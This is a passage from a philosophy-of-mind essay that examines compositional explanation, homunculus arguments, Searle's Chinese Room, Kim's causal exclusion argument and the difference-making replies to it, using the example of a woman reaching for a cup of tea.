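In the Brains Blog's *Understanding Compositional Explanations in the Sciences*, the philosopher Carl Gillett emphasises how different parts can be from the whole they make up. Chemists explain the hardness of a diamond by the bonds between carbon atoms, though no carbon atom is hard. Gillett says that the parts "jointly fill" the whole's role, though none plays it alone. The diamond also has no mass or energy beyond that of its parts. For the same reason, biologists no longer needed a special vital force once they had explained digestion by molecular processes. If the same holds for deciding, we need not look for an extra ingredient that is added when the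 parts come together. Gillett (2025), in *Reduction, Emergence and the Metaphysics in Science*, adds that scientists on both sides of the current dispute over reduction accept such explanations, but disagree about whether we should conclude from a successful one that only the parts exist.

Researchers test whether something is a working part by changing it and watching the whole, and by changing what the whole does and watching the part. Gillett objects that a vitalist could pass this test. If a vital force and certain molecules always changed together, the test would count the molecules as parts of the force, even though the two were merely connected. Bechtel concedes in *Explicating Top-Down Causation Using Networks and Dynamics* (2016) that the 2007 paper did not specify well enough when things make up a mechanism.

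### Can the whole act on its parts?

A whole also seems to influence its parts. When the woman gets up to fetch the tea, her muscle cells start using more glucose, apparently because she got up. Craver and Bechtel discuss a similar case, in which a man called Hal starts a game of tennis. On their account, Hal's playing consists partly of nerve signals arriving at his muscles. Those signals make the muscle cells use their stored chemical energy, which sets off the reactions that break down glucose. So one part of his playing causes changes in other parts, and the whole man does not have to act on his cells separately. They call the result a "mechanistically mediated effect".

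They assume without argument that wholes have effects at their own level. The tennis match therefore doesn't answer someone who suspects that the woman's neurons leave her nothing to do.

Amin, in *The Philosopher's Error*, thinks that wholes do sometimes cause changes in their parts by limiting what the parts can do, as riverbanks shape the flow of a river. Amin's example is a study of the brain's large-scale wiring by Weninger and colleagues (2022), who compared a model of the real wiring with one that had partly randomised connections. They found that the brain needs less energy to move from one state to another with the real wiring. Amin concludes that the wiring as a whole influences the smaller mechanisms inside it. Craver and Bechtel could reply that the wiring was there before the activity it channels. In that case it looks like an ordinary standing condition, such as the position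 of the marks on the running total.

### Do the parts have to be stupid?

Sober (1982), in *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?*, concludes that homunculi as clever as we are could explain why someone sees a page now but not what seeing is. If surgeons opened a man's head and found a clever homunculus at the controls, this would explain a great deal about why the man doesn't walk into walls. Similarly, an animal may digest its food partly because a parasite in its gut digests it, but this doesn't explain what digestion is, because we can ask the same question about the parasite. To explain what deciding is, we finally need parts that don't decide.

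The philosopher Carrie Figdor, in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, goes further and denies that the parts must be simpler than the whole. Planets rotate and so do the nuclei of their atoms, and we use the same equations to determine when either is rotating. She thinks mathematical models now play the same role in psychology. Ratcliff's model, developed on human subjects, also fits the choices of fruit flies, which researchers did not know in advance. If it also fit a group of neurons, we would have evidence that the neurons decide in the same sense as we do.

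But the drift-diffusion model also fits things that do not decide. Its mathematics came from the diffusion of a physical particle between boundaries, and a particle does not decide anything when it reaches one. Figdor concedes that a word such as "decide" need not keep its meaning when a model spreads to a new domain, but she regards this as true of "rotate" as well. She also grants that an explanation that credits the parts with deciding is incomplete until someone explains how they do it, which is what Dennett wanted to do with ever simpler parts.

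Dennett has kept the basic strategy but now regrets having pictured the homunculi as a committee with clear lines of reporting. Circuits in a computer get power whatever they do, but he thinks neurons have to compete for energy and raw materials, and that the successful ones gain influence in their networks. On this view a neuron is itself a little like an agent, and he says he stopped the regress "at least one step too early". He denies that a neuron is conscious in any rich sense, because if it is, "so is athlete's foot". The regress does not start again, because a neuron competing for nourishment does not have the goals we wanted to explain.

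### Brains, rooms and people

The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker argued in 2003 that it makes no sense for scientists to write that a brain decides or remembers. They said such words apply to people, and that applying them to a part of a person is a "mereological fallacy". According to Figdor, Dennett replied that homunculi have only "hemi-demi-semi-proto-quasi-pseudo" versions of our abilities. Figdor thinks neither side should settle by definition what scientists have to find out.

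The charge applies to some careless ways of talking, but not to the account of the device, which describes only a counter that adds and a switch that closes. If Bennett and Hacker are right, the woman decides, not her brain. A defender of her authorship will welcome this, and can still explain how she decides by what goes on in her brain.

John Searle's Chinese Room is a more serious challenge. In 1980 he imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English and boxes of Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the symbols by their shapes, copies out the ones the rules specify and passes them back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands no Chinese. Since he is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

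Many critics replied that Searle is only one part of the system. He does the work of the adders and switches, and no one expects them to understand anything. The whole system, with its rules and symbols, may understand Chinese even though he doesn't, just as the device finds the tea even though its switch doesn't. Searle's argument, taken as an inference from part to whole, is no better than Clarke's.

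Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This version doesn't depend on the fallacy of composition. Defenders of the system can say that his head now contains two sets of abilities that hardly connect. If he has read a menu in Chinese, he can answer questions about it in Chinese but not in English. The two sides disagree about whether the Chinese answers come with understanding, and Searle's report that he understands nothing comes from the English speaker. However, I think he does show that good answers alone don't compel anyone to credit the system with a mind.

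### The intentional stance

Dennett's own view of what it takes to have a mind would make the dispute easier to settle. In *Brainstorms*, Dennett (1981) argues that when two people both believe that snow is white, what they have in common is that we can predict what they will do by attributing that belief to them. They are unlikely to share a physical state of their brains, just as a grandfather clock, a digital watch and a sundial can all show ten o'clock without sharing any physical feature that makes it so. He also doubts that the two people run the same program.

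We make such predictions by taking what Dennett calls the intentional stance. We treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its needs, and expect it to do whatever would get it what it wants. A friend who knows that the woman wants tea, and that she believes it is in the pale tin, can predict that she will reach for the tin without knowing anything about neurons. Dennett admits that his formula looks circular, since it explains believing by attributions of belief. He thinks it is still informative if we can make the attributions systematically and they predict well.

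We could also take this stance toward the device and say that it wants tea and believes the tea is on the left. McCarthy talked this way about a thermostat. But we would lose very little by stopping, because the list of six parts predicts the arm's movements just as well. If we stopped talking this way about the woman, we would lose almost all our ability to predict what she does. A critic may say that this only reflects our ignorance, and that a being who could calculate the path of every particle in her would not need to consider her beliefs. Dennett has answered elsewhere that such a being would miss a real pattern, since a great many different arrangements of particles would all have ended with her holding the tea.

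### Behaviour and authorship

People don't seriously thank the device for finding the tea. So the account may explain how a system of simple parts can behave intelligently without explaining what makes a decision someone's own.

In *Conscious and nonconscious thought* (2026), the neuroscientist Michael Shadlen, one of the researchers behind the monkey recordings, argues that thoughts are provisional intentions, which often guide behaviour without awareness. He describes a mother who sleeps through city traffic but wakes at the faint cry of her baby. Her brain has evaluated the sounds, and the cry has met some criterion that the traffic did not. But we would hardly call her the author of a decision to wake up. If she then decides to let the baby settle by itself, that is her decision. Evidence may have built up to a threshold in both cases, so reaching a threshold does not by itself make her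 the author of a decision.

Control over the threshold might distinguish a person from the device. Whoever built the device fixed its thresholds at plus and minus two. People can move theirs, since experimental subjects respond more slowly when asked to be accurate and make more mistakes when asked to hurry. The editorial *Decision-making experiments under a philosophical analysis* reports that Shadlen and the philosopher Adina Roskies defend responsibility along related lines. They regard random noise in the brain as the background against which a person has to adopt policies, not as the source of freedom. One such policy might be to look twice before reaching in the dark.

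A woman who has come back with coffee too often can adopt that policy because of her mistakes, and we can fairly blame her if she doesn't. Attneave's method applies here too. A designer could add a part that counts past errors and moves the marks outwards when there are too many, and this part would need no understanding of policies. The woman's reasons for being careful are much richer than a count of errors, and which of her states represent her own point of view is a further question. But if being an author depends on what someone can do, there is no obvious point where explanation by simpler parts must stop. Adding another part will not persuade someone who thinks an author must be more than an arrangement of abilities.

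## If neurons are enough to cause an action, what is left for the mind to cause?

Even if a brain built from mindless parts can want tea and choose it, the wanting may not cause anything. When Craver and Bechtel explained how a man's tennis game makes his muscle cells burn more glucose, they assumed that wholes have effects of their own. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim spent much of his career arguing that nobody is entitled to assume this about minds unless the mind is the brain.

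Raatikainen (2018), in *Kim on Causation and Mental Causation*, notes that philosophers usually credit the argument to Norman Malcolm, who used it in 1968 to conclude that a person's reasons cannot cause what she does. Kim refined the argument from 1989 onwards and drew a different conclusion.

### Four claims about one cup

The argument, now known as the exclusion argument, rests on four claims that are each plausible:

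1. Mental causation: some events have mental causes.
2. Causal closure: every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
3. Distinctness: mental causes are distinct from physical ones.
4. Exclusion: an event with one sufficient cause has no other, distinct cause at the same time, unless it is overdetermined.

An effect is overdetermined when it has two distinct causes, each enough by itself. For example, a house burns down because someone drops a match in the rubbish just as lightning strikes the roof.

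The woman's hand moves towards the cup. If there is mental causation, her wanting tea caused the movement. But a moving hand is a physical event, so by closure it also had a sufficient physical cause, the firing of certain neurons. By distinctness, her wanting tea was not that firing. The movement therefore had a sufficient cause and another, distinct cause at the same time, which the exclusion principle allows only if the movement was overdetermined, like the fire. The match and the lightning had nothing to do with each other, but she wanted tea because her neurons were firing as they were, so the movement doesn't look overdetermined. At least one of the claims is therefore false. If we keep closure, distinctness and exclusion, we have to deny that her wanting tea caused the movement, because closure guarantees the movement a physical cause and nothing guarantees it a mental one.

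The words "at the same time" allow for chains of causes, such as the friend's suggestion leading to the woman's decision. But her wanting and its realizer occur at the same time.

The same problem seems to arise for any other thoughts her wanting might cause. Suppose it reminds her that there is no milk. That memory also has a realizer, a pattern of firing in her brain, and once the pattern is there, so is the memory. *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?* (Block, 2003) sets out Kim's reasoning that one mental state can cause another only by causing its realizer. But the realizer is physical, so it already has a sufficient physical cause, and the wanting seems to add nothing.

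### Why people believe each claim

Donald Davidson gave an influential argument for mental causation in 1963. A student may want both to impress her teacher and to know the answer, yet ask her question for only one of these reasons. The natural way to say which reason she acted on is to say which one caused her to ask. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* adds an argument from knowledge. A machine that prints random syllogisms might print a million invalid ones and then happen to print a valid one with true premises. The premises support the conclusion, but the machine doesn't know that the conclusion is true, apparently because the premises did not lead it to the conclusion.

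Philosophers often defend closure by appealing to conservation laws. Descartes thought the total quantity of motion in the world stays the same, but that a soul could change a body's direction without changing its speed. Leibniz showed that bodies conserve momentum, which depends on direction as well as speed. In the nineteenth century Hermann von Helmholtz added the conservation of energy, and it became hard to see how a soul could push anything without adding energy to the world.

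The conservation laws support causal closure less than they seem to. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they do not say which kinds of energy exist, so a special mental energy would be consistent with them if it were conserved too. The philosopher C. D. Broad suggested in 1925 that a soul might only redistribute the energy that the brain already has. The better evidence for closure is still that physiologists have succeeded in tracing movements without finding any purely mental cause, though past success can't prove that there are no exceptions.

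The usual argument that mental states are distinct from neural states is multiple realizability, which Hilary Putnam put forward in 1967. Humans, cats and octopuses can presumably all feel pain, though their nervous systems differ greatly. If pain were identical with one kind of neural activity, nothing without that activity could be in pain. The argument also applies to one person over time. The woman has probably wanted tea many times since she was a student, and her brain is unlikely to have been in exactly the same state each time.

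Kim called exclusion "virtually an analytic truth", meaning that it is true almost by definition. He also argued that, because people act on their reasons many times a day, it would be an incredible coincidence if two separate causes converged on the same movement every time. He thought it extravagant to suppose two causes where one is enough. Finally, he argued that if causing something is like pushing it, and the neurons already supply the whole push, a second push should either move the hand too far or do nothing.

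The argument from coincidence is good against a soul that works independently of the brain, but much weaker against a mental state that depends on the brain. When one thing depends on another, it is not surprising that they occur together.

### Giving up mental causation

Epiphenomenalists keep the other three claims and accept that minds have no effects on bodies. The biologist T. H. Huxley defended this view in 1874, comparing consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which accompanies the engine's work without helping to drive it. On his view, the woman's feeling of deciding is a sign of what her brain is about to do.

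Her wanting always seems to come before her reach. Epiphenomenalists can explain this by saying that the brain state that moves her hand also produces the wanting. But if only a law of nature connects that brain state to the wanting, the same brain state could in principle have come with a desire for broccoli, and she would still have picked up the cup of tea.

Another objection is that if feelings do nothing, it is odd that animals evolved to have them. Frank Jackson, who defended a form of epiphenomenalism in 1982, replied that feelings could be a by-product of something useful, as the weight of a polar bear's coat is a by-product of its warmth. This is a fair answer, but epiphenomenalism is still hard to accept, because it implies that Huxley's thoughts about consciousness had no influence on what he wrote about it.

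A compromise is to say that mental events cause other mental events but no physical ones. Dennett objected that a woman's pain would then make her believe she is about to scream, but would not make her scream. The problem about the milk also applies to this compromise.

### Giving up closure

Interactionists such as Descartes hold that a non-physical mind moves the body, so they deny that physical causes are always sufficient. They must explain how a soul could move a body it cannot touch, as Elisabeth of Bohemia asked Descartes. They also face what Kim and others call the pairing problem. Suppose there are two exactly similar souls and two bodies. Souls have no location, so we cannot pair each soul with the body it is inside, and it is unclear what else could make a soul belong to one body rather than the other.

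Emergentists also deny closure, at least at the level of particles, but they do not appeal to souls. They hold that matter organised as a brain has powers that its particles and their interactions do not account for. If so, her decision would have effects of its own. But the particles in her head would then behave in ways that physicists could not predict from what particles do elsewhere, and no one has observed this in a brain.

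Gibb's *Physical Determinability* develops a subtler form of dualism, on which mental events do not cause physical events but enable other physical events to cause them. She calls mental events "double preventers" because they stop something that would have stopped the effect. If a neighbour catches the dog before it can jump up at the woman's arm, he has helped the cup reach her hand without touching either of them. On Gibb's model, the mind would be like the neighbour. An investigator could trace the movement from neuron to neuron without finding a gap. For the same reason, though, it is hard to see what observation could favour her model over the view that the neurons cause the movement without the mind's help.

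### Giving up distinctness

In the 1950s U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart argued that sensations are brain processes. If wanting tea is a brain state, then the desire and the brain state are a single cause of the hand's movement, just as the morning star and Venus are a single source of light. Robb (2013), in *The Identity Theory as a Solution to the Exclusion Problem*, defends the simplest form of this answer, that every mental property is a physical property.

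Davidson held three principles that seem to conflict: some mental events cause physical ones, causes and effects always fall under strict laws, and there are no strict laws about the mental. He held the third because we attribute beliefs and desires by asking what would make a person reasonable, and physics has no such standard. His solution in 1970 was to identify every mental event with a physical event without reducing the mental to the physical. Strict laws apply to the event under its physical description. He called this anomalous monism, since there is only one kind of event but there are no strict laws about the mental.

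Davidson's critics replied that an event has its effects because of only some of its properties. When a soprano's high note shatters a glass, it does so because of its pitch, not the meaning of its words. If strict laws involve only physical properties, then the fact that an event in the woman's brain was a desire for tea may be as irrelevant to her reach as the soprano's words are to the glass. Davidson answered that events have the same effects however we describe them, but most philosophers have found this unsatisfying because it leaves open whether it mattered that she wanted tea.

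A full identity theory avoids this problem but has to explain how an octopus and a person could share a mental state when their brains are so different. Kim's answer was that the identities are local, so hunger in a person is one physical state and hunger in a shark is another. The concept "hunger" applies to both because the two states do the same job, but there is no property of hunger that the two animals share. This lets hunger cause behavior in each animal, but it means that a psychologist who studies hunger in general isn't studying a single kind of state.

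### Giving up exclusion

Most philosophers who want to keep the other three claims, as nonreductive physicalists do, reject the exclusion principle. They are often called compatibilists, though this has nothing to do with free will. In his review of Kim's *Physicalism, Or Something Near Enough*, Melnyk offers a counterexample. Drinking five whiskies was enough to make him tipsy, and so was drinking a certain amount of alcohol. These are different causes, since whisky isn't pure alcohol, but nobody would say that he got drunk twice over. He concludes that two causes can each be sufficient if they are closely enough related.

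How close is close enough? Bennett (2007), in *Exclusion Again*, says that nonreductive physicalists can't simply insist that mind and brain are distinct and then add that of course they don't compete. She proposes a test. Two causes overdetermine an effect only if both of these statements are true:

- If the first had happened without the second, the effect would still have happened.
- If the second had happened without the first, the effect would still have happened.

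They also have to be more than trivially true. A statement about what would follow from an impossible situation is true by default, so it doesn't count.

Two marksmen who hit the same victim pass the test, since either shot would have killed him without the other. If two people push a car that neither could move alone, both statements are false. If one person moves a car while another only pretends to push, just one statement is true.

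Bennett then applies the test to pain and the firing of C-fibres, the nerve fibres that philosophers traditionally use as a stand-in for whatever underlies pain. Suppose a man touches a hot stove and pulls his hand away. The statement to test is that if his C-fibres had fired without any pain, he would still have pulled it away. C-fibres can fire without pain, for instance in a petri dish, but fibres in a dish do not move anyone's hand. The connections to the rest of the nervous system that make the firing painful also allow it to move the hand. So the statement is false, and the movement is not overdetermined.

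Someone may object that the fibres alone were never the sufficient cause, and that we should include their connections and surroundings. On a physicalist's view, these could not all be present without the pain, so the statement is true only because the situation it describes cannot occur. However we describe the physical cause, mind and brain fail the test for overdetermination, which helps the physicalist.

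Dualists have a harder time avoiding this problem. If only a law of nature connects the firing to the pain, the smallest change that would remove the pain is a momentary lapse in that law, with everything physical left as it was. By closure, the hand would still move. So dualists who accept closure are left with something like the case of two marksmen, where either shot would have been enough.

Bennett's answer has a weak spot. As the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* cautioned, some mental facts may depend on more than the brain. Perhaps a person can want tea, as opposed to some indistinguishable drink, only if she or people around her have had contact with tea. If so, the woman's neurons could have been wired and firing just as they were without her wanting tea, and her hand would presumably still have gone to the cup. It would also have gone there if she had wanted tea and slightly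 different neurons had fired. Her desire, described as a desire for tea, may then pass both halves of the test after all. Bennett's answer works best for states such as pain, which seem to depend on what is happening in the body at the time.

Bennett also says explicitly that passing or failing the test does not settle whether the mind causes anything. She compares the mind to someone looking for work, and the exclusion problem to the claim that there are no job openings. Her argument shows at most that there is an opening. Critics can still compare a mental state to a knife's shadow and its realizer to the knife. The shadow is there whenever someone is stabbed, but it never does any harm.

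Sydney Shoemaker and Jessica Wilson hold that a mental state's causal powers are some of the powers of the physical state that realizes it. C-fibre firing can make a person wince, and it could also tip a very sensitive scale, but pain has only the power to cause wincing and similar effects. When several soldiers fire at a man and one bullet kills him, the salvo doesn't compete with that bullet. In the same way, the brain state doesn't compete with the pain, because the pain's contribution is part of the brain state's. Bennett (2024), in *Emergence, Exclusion, and the Proper Subset of Powers Strategy*, argues that the view's advantages come with drawbacks. One worry in the earlier literature is that a whole depends on its parts, so if pain is part of what the brain state can do, the brain state would seem to depend on the pain. Physicalists think the pain depends on the brain state.

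### Does causal power drain away?

Neurons are made of molecules, and molecules of atoms. If the firing of the woman's neurons leaves nothing for her wanting to cause, then the chemistry of the neurons should leave nothing for the firing to cause, and the physics of the particles should leave nothing for the chemistry to cause. Philosophers call this the generalisation problem. If Kim's argument is good, it seems to show that smoking, earthquakes and everything else above the level of fundamental physics cause nothing.

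Block, a nonreductive physicalist, adds that there may be no fundamental level, since physicists have not ruled out that the particles they now treat as basic are made of smaller things, and so on without end. In that case, if the exclusion principle were true, causal power would drain away forever and nothing would cause anything. He imagines a tobacco company's lawyer arguing that nobody can blame his client for any deaths until physicists find out whether matter has a bottom level. We would laugh at this lawyer, and Block thinks we should reject the exclusion principle for the same reason.

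Kim could reply that any conclusion about cancer depends on some remote possibility being false. It would also be false that smoking causes cancer if the world had come into existence five seconds ago. But Block points out that this is only a sceptic's fantasy, while physicists could take seriously the question of whether matter can be divided for ever. Our methods for finding out what causes cancer don't depend on the answer. Before the atomic theory, people who thought that matter could be divided for ever did not doubt that fires cause smoke.

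In *Mind in a Physical World* (1998), Kim replied that causes compete only when they are properties of the same thing. The woman's wanting and her neural state are both properties of her, so they compete, but her properties do not compete with those of her molecules. A ten-kilogram table makes a scale read ten kilograms, which neither its six-kilogram top nor its four-kilogram pedestal can do alone. Collins made the same point about wholes. But the top and the pedestal can do it together, and the scale does not read twenty kilograms with the table on it. Block also notes that the woman herself has chemical and atomic properties as well as neural ones. Even if causal power can't drain from her to her molecules, it could still drain from her neural properties to her atomic ones.

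Kim's better reply appeals to identity. Being water is the same as being made of H2O molecules, so water cannot lose its causal powers to H2O. He says that, in general, the physical properties of a whole are identical with its having certain parts in a certain arrangement. Causal powers stop draining to lower levels wherever there is such an identity, and in his 2005 book he added that they would stop even if there were no bottom level. He had already addressed Block's challenge in *Blocking Causal Drainage and Other Maintenance Chores with Mental Causation*, where he also slightly reformulated the argument.

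Block answers that many physical properties are multiply realizable too. Diamond and glass are both rigid, though diamond is a crystal and glass is not. Rigidity therefore isn't identical with either structure, yet it seems to have effects. Kim could reply that "rigidity" names two different properties, much as "jade" names two different minerals, as he argued about pain in humans and Martians. But it is strange to split rigidity in two when bodies of both kinds obey the same laws of motion for as long as they stay rigid.

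If local identities are enough to preserve the causal power of a property such as rigidity, they should also preserve the causal power of the woman's wanting. If they are not enough, then neither the mind nor much of what ordinary science studies causes anything. Kim accepted the first option for most of the mind.

### Kim's final position

Kim's *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005) divides the mind in two and puts beliefs, desires and intentions in the part that can be reduced to the physical. To intend to have tea is to be in some state that does a certain job, such as leading a person to put the kettle on. In the woman, a brain state does this job, so that brain state is her intention. Her intention therefore does move her hand, through the causal power of her neurons.

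Kim thought we can conceive of a state that does everything pain does but feels like an itch. He concluded that the felt qualities of experience, which philosophers call qualia, cannot be defined by what they do, so they cannot be reduced to anything physical and have no effects. He called them a "mental residue". But he argued that the similarities and differences between qualia can be reduced, and so can have effects. Someone sorting green tea from black by colour needs only to see that the colours differ, however each one looks to her. Kim therefore thought that physicalism was not the whole truth, but was near enough.

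Melnyk finds Kim's case for reducing beliefs thin. Kim argues that it would be incoherent to deny beliefs to something that functions and behaves exactly as we do. But philosophers have imagined cases that seem to show otherwise, such as a body that behaves like a person only because Martians are controlling it. Melnyk also asks how defining pain or belief by its job makes a brain state's being a pain or a belief matter to what that state causes, and he finds no answer in the book. Davidson's critics made much the same complaint.

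Kim's argument still shapes research on consciousness. In *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness*, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi use it to argue that scientific theories face a dilemma: they must either introduce mental causes that conflict with physics or describe structures that cause nothing. They answer that the laws of physics describe how one state follows another but not what causes what. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) argue in *Position* that a machine can mimic feeling without having any, but they cite only Kim's other thesis, that felt qualities resist functional explanation.

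The nature of causation may matter more here than Kim first allowed. Raatikainen shows that Kim's early papers treated causation as a matter of laws, while his later ones required a cause to produce its effect by passing on energy or momentum. In 2007 Kim wrote that "agency requires the productive/generative conception of causation". Barry Loewer objected that fundamental physics has no place for production in this sense. Bennett doubts that giving up the idea of production would solve the exclusion problem, since we would still have to explain why two causes do not overdetermine their effect. But some philosophers who think of a cause as whatever makes the difference to an effect argue that the woman's intention caused her reach and that the firing of those particular neurons did not.

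## Could the intention be the cause of an action when its neural basis is not?

Yablo's response to the exclusion problem starts with a pigeon, Sophie, who pecks at red things and nothing else. When she sees a crimson disk, she pecks at it. Crimson is a shade of red, and the disk's being crimson was enough to make her peck. The exclusion principle therefore implies that the disk's crimson color, not its redness, caused the peck.

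Most of us would say that Sophie the pigeon pecked because the disk was red, not because it was crimson. She would have pecked at a scarlet disk too, so it is misleading to cite the exact shade. It is no better to say that she pecked because the disk was coloured, since she ignores blue disks. Yablo argued in 1992 that a cause has to be proportional to its effect, meaning that it includes most of what mattered and little that did not. He thought that a mental state is related to the neural state that realizes it as red is to crimson. If so, the exact firing of the woman's neurons contains more detail than her reach needed, and her wanting tea contains about the right amount.

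### Changing one thing to change another

Yablo's principle fits well with an account of causation that the philosopher James Woodward set out in 2003. On this "interventionist" account, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y while the other relevant factors stay fixed. We could test whether Huxley's steam whistle drives the locomotive by silencing the whistle, but not by letting all the steam out of the boiler, because the loss of steam would itself stop the train. Woodward therefore requires that an intervention take control of X away from its usual causes, affect Y only through X, and be independent of anything else that causes Y.

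McDonald explains in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims* that by this standard both the colour and the exact shade are causally relevant to Sophie's pecking. Swapping a taupe disk for a scarlet one changes what she does, and so does swapping a disk that is not red for one that is. But every change between red and not red changes her behaviour, while many changes of shade, such as taupe to cyan, do not. Some philosophers take this as a reason to prefer the explanation that cites the colour, though both explanations are true. Others make proportionality a condition on being a cause, which lets them say that the shade did not cause the peck.

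### The monkey's reach

Woodward applied his account to an experiment that the neuroscientist Richard Andersen and his colleagues at Caltech published in 2004. They recorded from single neurons in the parietal reach region of monkeys, an area towards the back of the brain whose activity encodes plans to reach for particular targets. A computer program used the neurons' firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. It was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

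A firing rate is an average, so neurons can have the same rate even though they spike at different times. Many detailed patterns of firing can therefore realize the same intention. Weslake, in *Difference-making, Closure, and Exclusion*, adds that once we know the overall rates, we learn nothing more about what the monkey intends from the details of how each neuron fired.

Philosophers who use this case simplify it by supposing that a monkey with a given intention always makes the matching reach, although the program was wrong about a third of the time. Andersen's group also had to infer the intentions from the movements that followed, so their data directly link firing rates to reaches. There is now other evidence that such signals encode intentions. According to BrainFacts (2022), Andersen later showed that researchers can decode the intentions of paralysed patients, who cannot make the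 movements they intend.

Suppose a monkey reaches for a piece of fruit. A particular pattern of neural activity realized its intention and was enough to bring about the reach. List and Menzies argue in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009) that the intention nevertheless caused the reach and the neural activity did not.

### Two conditions

Their argument rests on the idea that a cause makes a difference to its effect. F makes a difference to G if two conditions hold:

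1. In every relevantly similar situation where F is present, G is present.
2. In every relevantly similar situation where F is absent, G is absent.

Condition 1 rules out causes that are too vague, and condition 2 rules out causes that are too specific. Suppose a drug comes in doses of 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 mg, and patients recover only on 150 mg or more. One patient takes 150 mg and recovers. "He took more than 50 mg" fails condition 1, because 100 mg would not have cured him. "He took exactly 150 mg" fails condition 2, because 200 mg would also have cured him. "He took at least 150 mg" meets both.

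The monkey's intention also meets both conditions. The pattern of neural firing that realizes it fails condition 2, because without that exact pattern, another would have realized the same intention and the monkey would still have reached for the fruit.

For their proofs, List and Menzies restate the conditions in terms of possible worlds, or complete ways things might have gone, ranked by their similarity to the actual world. "If she had not wanted tea, she would not have reached" is true if she does not reach in any of the most similar worlds where she does not want tea. David Lewis, who developed this method, held that no other world is as similar to the actual world as it is to itself. List and Menzies allow other worlds to tie with it. Without ties, condition 1 would hold for any F and G that both actually occurred, and it could not rule out vague causes.

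### Three patterns and a trembling finger

List and Menzies then ask whether a mental state and its realizer can both make a difference to the same effect. They prove that the answer depends on the case.

Suppose any of three neural patterns, A, B or C, could realize the woman's intention to take the tea, and today it is A. Her hand goes to the cup, and her little finger trembles on the way.

| In her brain | Does her hand go to the cup? | Does her finger tremble? |
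|---|---|---|
| Pattern A (what happened) | Yes | Yes |
| Pattern B | Yes | No |
| Pattern C | Yes | No |
| No intention to take the tea | No | No |

Suppose also that if she were not in pattern A, she would be in B or C. Her intention makes a difference to where her hand goes, because the hand goes to the cup in all three rows with the intention and not in the fourth. Pattern A fails condition 2, since B or C would have sent her hand to the same place. List and Menzies call this downwards exclusion, because the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one. They prove that it happens whenever the mental state makes a difference and the effect would still have occurred in some of the closest situations where that state had a different realizer.

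By contrast, pattern A meets both conditions for causing the trembling, because the finger trembles with A and not without it. Whether the intention meets them depends on how easily B or C could have occurred. If they could have occurred just as easily as A, the woman might well have had the same intention and a steady finger, so the intention fails condition 1. This is upwards exclusion, in which the realizer is the cause and the intention is not. If B and C were more remote possibilities, she is in pattern A in all the closest situations in which she has the intention. The intention then meets both conditions too, so the trembling has a cause at each level.

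The realizer can also be the cause instead of the intention because the intention fails condition 2. This would happen if the finger would have trembled even without any intention to take the tea, but would have stayed steady in B or C.

List and Menzies call a causal relation realization-sensitive if small changes in how the higher-level state is realized would remove the effect. The woman's intention is related in this way to the trembling, at least if B and C are remote, but not to the movement of her hand towards the cup. They prove that a higher-level state and its realizer both cause an effect only when the higher-level relation is realization-sensitive. Weslake gives a similar example, in which a man's intention to dial a number causes both the dialling and a shaking of his hand.

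They expect most causal relations that psychologists study to be insensitive, because we generally want causal claims to hold despite small changes in circumstances. Lewis imagined writing a letter of recommendation that wins someone a job. The candidate who would otherwise have got it takes a job in a distant city, marries there and has descendants, who eventually die. Those deaths would not have happened without the letter, but we hesitate to say it caused them, because almost any small change along the way would have broken the connection.

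If List and Menzies are right, Kim was wrong to think that the exclusion principle is "virtually an analytic truth", and we have to find out for each system whether a mental state or its realizer excludes the other. They also reject Kim's assumption that a mental state gets its causal power from its realizer. The woman's intention can cause her hand to go to the cup even though the neural pattern that realizes the intention does not.

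The cause of her reach may still be a brain state. The firing rates that Andersen's program used are also neural, and in the tidied-up case they meet both conditions as well as the monkey's intention does. A reductive materialist can therefore say that the intention is the overall rate, and that Yablo's principle only rules out describing the cause in too much neural detail. List and Menzies allow that some mental properties may turn out to be identical with physical ones. To reject the reductive view in the woman's case, someone would have to show that she could have the same intention while in a different coarse neural state.

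### Hemlock, rocks and crimson disks

McDonnell (2017), in *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality*, objects that if causes must be proportional, many ordinary causal claims are false. We say that drinking hemlock killed Socrates, though another poison would have killed him too, and that the dog's bark woke the baby, though any loud noise would have.

In his hardest case, Suzy picks up the only rock and breaks a window with it. If she hadn't, Billy would have thrown it, and he never misses. Philosophers agree that Suzy's throw broke the window. But her throw fails condition 2, while the more general "a child threw the rock" meets it. Suzy's throw seems to be related to a child's throw as pattern A is to the woman's intention. If we aren't prepared to deny that Suzy's throw was a cause, it is hard to see why we should deny that pattern A was.

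McDonald replies that we always judge causal claims against alternatives. When someone says that drinking hemlock killed Socrates, we assume the alternative was his not drinking it, and given that alternative the claim is proportional. If his jailer had had to give him either hemlock leaves or hemlock milk, we would naturally say that consuming hemlock killed him, not that drinking it did.

She adds that we should treat two things that could both happen as separate factors, so that we can hold one fixed while we vary the other. If Socrates could have both eaten and drunk hemlock, we should ask what would have happened if he had neither eaten nor drunk any. This would save Suzy's throw as a cause if there were a rock for each child, since we could hold fixed that Billy doesn't throw. But there is only one rock, so the two throws seem to exclude each other, just as patterns A and B do, and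 McDonald's defence works less well for Suzy than for Socrates.

Weslake thinks the trouble lies in the word "every" in condition 2. Suppose nobody waters a plant and it dies. Overwatering would have killed it too, so on the strict test the lack of water was not the cause. The test instead implies that the cause was the plant's being "either not watered or overwatered", which is an odd thing to call a cause. Weslake says that a cause only has to make a difference compared with some relevant alternative, as most interventionists have held. The lack of water passes this test, since a moderate amount would have saved the plant. The crimson of the disk passes too, because Sophie would not have pecked at a blue one. We still prefer to say that she pecked because the disk was red, and Weslake's explanation is that this tells us more about when she pecks.

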